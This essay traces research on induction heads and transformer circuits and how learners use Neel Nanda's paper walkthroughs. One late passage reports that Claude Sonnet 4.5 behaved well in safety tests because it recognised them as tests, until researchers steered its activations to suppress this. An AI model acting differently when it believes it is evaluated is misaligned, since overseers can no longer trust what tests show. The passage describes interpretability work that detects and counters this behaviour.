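Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short period, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A gain of 0.4 multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5 on a typical prediction. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a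 visible bump.

When the team removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They ran no such experiment on their largest models, so the evidence that induction heads cause most of the in-context learning there was only correlational. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also matched text in more abstract ways. One attended to the matching word in another language when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal.

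Later work suggests that an induction head can form in stages rather than in a single sudden change. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified two-layer model that learns to recall the label paired with an item. They proved that training can move the model's weights in only 19 directions, and found that three of these account for the induction head. When they let only those three vary, the model learned the parts of the induction head in the reverse of the order it uses them. It first learned to output what its second layer retrieves, then to match the current item, and last to attend to the previous token. The induction head took time proportional to N² to emerge, where N is the number of pairs in the text. The proofs assume very regular data and weights that start at zero, so it is unclear how far this order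 applies to language models.

The training data don't seem to contain a sudden trigger for induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples that contribute most to induction heads are spread evenly through training. Masking 95% of the examples in the period when induction heads normally appear did not stop them from forming. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models with about a billion parameters each. The induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in two of the models and about 6 billion in the third, which had different training data. The tendency to attend to the first token developed much later in the first two models, reaching its halfway point after 264 and 419 billion tokens.

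Induction heads also differ within a model. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and another to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it. A head that looked only for the token that last followed the current one could not do that. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a likely reason: separate heads identify which earlier passages resemble the current one. Removing those heads made the induction heads worse at learning from the text. In a controlled prediction task, *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* found that induction heads use partial matches and give more weight to closer matches.

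*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words. They attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning, which also lets them translate it. These heads work alongside the ones that copy single tokens. When the researchers disabled 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model began to paraphrase text it would otherwise have repeated exactly, according to the paper's project page. Models need fewer induction heads if they have another way to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copying component formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better.

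Researchers now dispute the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shown by a set of examples, such as translating into French. Few heads belonged to both groups, and the function-vector heads mattered more on few-shot tasks, which a model has to infer from a few examples.

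The result depends partly on the measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did in all three models it tested. On ordinary prediction, however, the harm from removing induction heads kept growing later in the text. It eventually exceeded the harm from removing function-vector heads in two of the models, one deepened during training and one that runs some layers repeatedly. Olsson and colleagues had based their claim on the second kind of measure, how much prediction improves over the course of a text.

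## How newcomers have used the walkthrough

Two people who had watched the video described their experience under the LessWrong post. One, a master's student in AI with a background in mathematics, had tried to read the paper before with little success. The student went through it again for a reading group, this time with the video, and felt able to follow its overall results pretty well. The student found it most helpful to hear which parts of the mathematics matter and which, like tensor products, don't.

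The other viewer called the video fantastic but still hadn't "quite figured it out" and expected to watch at least parts of it again. The viewer had the most trouble with induction heads and asked for more examples of them, a better way of writing mathematics on screen, and links to the other papers Nanda mentioned. Nanda replied that he had since bought a graphics tablet and linked to a tutorial on induction heads.

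These two comments are weak evidence, because both viewers chose to watch a three-hour video and write about it, and both were judging their own understanding. The student also had help from a reading group. The second comment is still a useful warning, because Nanda puts induction heads among the things newcomers should study most closely. The circuit involves two heads in different layers that read from different positions, which is hard to follow from speech and rough sketches.

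Nobody seems to have measured what people learn from the video, for instance by testing both viewers and people who had only read the paper. A view count wouldn't measure this, since it doesn't show how many viewers got as far as induction heads, which come late in the paper.

### More walkthroughs

Nanda was pleased with how little work the recording had taken and soon made others. He also began recording himself doing research. In one of these videos, he investigates whether a transformer can derive token positions on its own.

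Nanda's next paper walkthrough covered a paper he hadn't worked on. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, he talks to three of its authors, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien. They had reverse-engineered a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that predicts which name comes next in a sentence. If John and Mary go shopping and John hands the milk to somebody, for example, the next name should be "Mary". Nanda wanted to understand the paper better himself. He split the video into about an hour on the main themes and a second part on the technical details, so viewers could stop after the first. Alongside the video, he posted a list of projects for viewers to try, such as finding out how GPT-2 handles three-letter acronyms.

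In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, Nanda and Charles Frye, of the training organization Full-Stack Deep Learning, read through a paper that Nanda had helped write. They made the video for people who hadn't read the paper, although Nanda expected viewers to get more from it if they already knew "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits". The first part ends partway through the paper.

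Nanda encouraged other researchers to make such videos, arguing that their "effort to usefulness ratio is way better than writing papers". This somewhat overstates the videos' advantage, because he could record the first one in an evening only because a large team had already done the research and written it up. Viewers also have to do some of the work he saved, since the video is three unedited hours of one author's opinions, with no written summary to search.

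Still, other people besides the student have got further with a video than with a paper. In his 2024 reading list, Nanda links to walkthroughs of several later papers. One is about distributed alignment search, a method that uses training to find which part of a model's activations carries a particular piece of information. He had heard that some people found that paper impenetrable but its walkthrough easy.

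### Before or after the paper?

Nanda has changed his mind about when to watch the first walkthrough. In his 2022 list, he presented it as an optional aid. Between that list and the 2024 one, he told beginners to code GPT-2 first and then, as an optional extra, to learn the first half of the paper, up to the two-layer models. He gave the video as the main resource for this and the paper as a further extra. He also recommended watching all three paper walkthroughs before digging too deep into the papers.

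By 2024 he had reversed the order because he had heard that the video works best after the paper. He didn't say who had told him or how many people had. The reversal makes sense because the video shows an author commenting on the paper as he reads it, and many of his comments will mean little to someone who doesn't know what the paper is about. But the student's experience suggests that someone stuck on the paper shouldn't wait to finish it before watching the video.

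In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, updated in September 2025, Nanda gives the paper and the walkthrough a smaller place. He wants beginners to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research. The paper appears under linear algebra. Nanda highly recommends giving it to a language model and having the model write exercises that test the reader's intuitions about transformers. The walkthrough has no entry in this first stage, though Nanda points readers to his YouTube channel. He later recommends his research recordings to show how fast to work. When experiments are quick to run, he thinks a researcher should make a new plot every few minutes.

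He also lists four techniques that beginners should be able to code themselves:

- activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which components affect the answer
- linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's activations
- sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large number of features, only a few of them active at once
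- looking at the texts that activate part of a model most strongly

The paper's method of multiplying out weight matrices isn't among them. The most similar technique is direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into the contributions of separate components. Nanda lists it as nice to have.

Even in this smaller role, the paper can be too difficult at first. One learner who followed the guide and kept public notes wrote beside the paper that it was "kind of too complicated for me right now", and went on to code a small GPT-2 from Nanda's template.

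### Courses and learners' notes

The guide sends beginners to ARENA, a free course of coding exercises in AI safety. In *New ARENA material*, a post from late February 2026, an ARENA developer recommends building a transformer from scratch before any of the new exercises, and says the introduction to mechanistic interpretability is useful preparation for some of them. The new exercises cover probes, the study of misaligned behavior and other recent topics. The post doesn't mention the paper or the video, but the older chapters have their own reading lists. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, which is based on ARENA, includes exercises on induction heads as a core resource and makes the circuit from the second walkthrough optional. So a student can now learn much of the paper's content through coding exercises.

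ARENA used to tell students to write the code without an AI assistant, partly because working through the exact matrix multiplications in attention helps them understand it. Its developer now leans toward letting them use language models to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Students who do so may skip the practice that the paper and the video assume.

University teachers still assign the paper. The Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, makes it one of three core readings on transformer structure in its course. In *Interpretability*, a lecture for a course on language processing, Minneker (2026) has students trace computations through models with zero, one and two layers, as the paper does. At the University of Amsterdam, ILLC's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, a student project for 2025–26, offers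 the paper as a starting point for anyone who wants to begin early. The project requires some Python but no technical knowledge of language models, far less preparation than Nanda recommends.

The video appears mostly in notes that learners publish about the paper. *My Notes for Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January 2025, works through the one-layer models and gives the equation for two layers. It stops just before induction heads because its author found the rest too detailed and mathematical to summarize, and it ends by telling readers that they can ignore the whole write-up and watch Nanda's video. Another learner's undated review of the same paper lists Nanda's walkthrough as the first of its two references.

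In 2025 notes on "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", a third learner seems to record a remark Nanda made in the video. Where the paper discusses superposition, the learner writes that Nanda refers to the "toy model paper", which appeared in September 2022. The learner also explains that a model can store 10,000 features in a much smaller space if only about 100 of them occur at a time. The 2021 paper couldn't have cited the 2022 one, so the reference is a small example of what a viewer gains from Nanda's hindsight.

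These notes show that some people were still finding the video more than two years after Nanda made it, but not how many, or whether it taught them more than the paper would have. People who publish their notes are probably more diligent than most, and those who gave up on the video early are unlikely to have written about it.

Learners who rely on the paper alone can also miss later criticism. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a careful set of notes from April 2026, doesn't mention the video. It repeats without qualification the claim Shlegeris refuted, that one-layer models are an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. It also says that induction heads drive much of in-context learning, which researchers now dispute for large models. It is unclear whether Nanda corrected the first claim in the video, but he warns readers about it in his 2024 list.

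### The vocabulary in 2026

Researchers still use the paper's terms, including for models it didn't consider. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) is about diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. At a masked position, an induction head has to search for a matching neighbor, because the token at its own position is hidden. One head in the first layer writes the neighboring token's identity at the masked position and at the positions the induction head might copy from, and the induction head compares them.

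In the earlier expansion of a head's score, this is the part that combines Q- and K-composition, o_i^T W_QK o_j. The researchers measured each part in the induction heads of six models. This part added 2.7 to 8.3 to the attention score of the correct source, and every other part added less than 2.4. They also examined the OV circuit of one representative head. Attending to a token raised that token's logit above all others for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary, so copying is imperfect here too.

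*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same division to study how models report concepts that researchers have injected into their activations. An injection can change a head's output by changing where the head attends, or by changing what it finds there. If a is the list of attention weights and V holds the value vectors, the change in the output is

Δo = W_O (ΔV)^T a^I + W_O (V^0)^T Δa

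where 0 marks the normal run and I the run with the injection. The first term comes from the changed values and the second from the changed attention. Someone who has learned to separate the QK and OV circuits can read this equation without much help.

Later work has used the terms more loosely, however. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) equates the QK circuit with the attention map and calls it "already legible", because anyone can plot it. Elhage and colleagues used the term for the weights that produce the map, and Shlegeris's example shows how hard it can be to predict the map from those weights.

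Some researchers also doubt that the attention head is the right unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a small model's attention weights into simpler pieces and found that the pieces that form the attention values often weren't confined to particular heads. The paper still describes its results in terms of QK interactions and OV circuits, and it suggests looking for something like virtual attention heads among the pieces.

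### How far reverse engineering can go

Nanda no longer expects anyone to reverse-engineer a whole model, a dream he calls "basically doomed" in his 2025 guide. He thinks models have some understandable high-level structure that drives their important behavior, along with a very long tail of minor heuristics. One can ignore the tail for many practical purposes, but not to guarantee that a model is safe.

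He also warns newcomers about past fads, including some of his own work. He no longer recommends studying toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. He says that finding the heads responsible for one narrow task, the subject of his second walkthrough, isn't enough for a new paper unless the circuit reveals something deeper about the model. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, he said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

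In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December, Nanda (2025) explained what his team at Google DeepMind was doing instead. One of his examples came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appeared perfectly well behaved in safety tests because it detected that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, it seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and they could measure its behavior again. Nanda stressed that the search for near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result. His team now checks its methods on practical tasks like this one, though he still sees a place for curiosity-driven research.

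Nanda held much the same view in July 2026. In *Lessons from Neel Nanda*, Buteau quotes him as saying on Google DeepMind's podcast that researchers may need to be "a bit more realistic" about understanding all the messy details.

An exercise in the 2025 guide gives a fair idea of what a beginner now needs from the older material. The reader collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, takes the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets, and adds it to the residual stream while the model generates text. If this works, the model's answers become happier. To understand why this might work, a beginner has to know that every layer reads from and adds to the same stream, which the paper explains in its overview, but doesn't need to know path expansion or the eigenvalue test.
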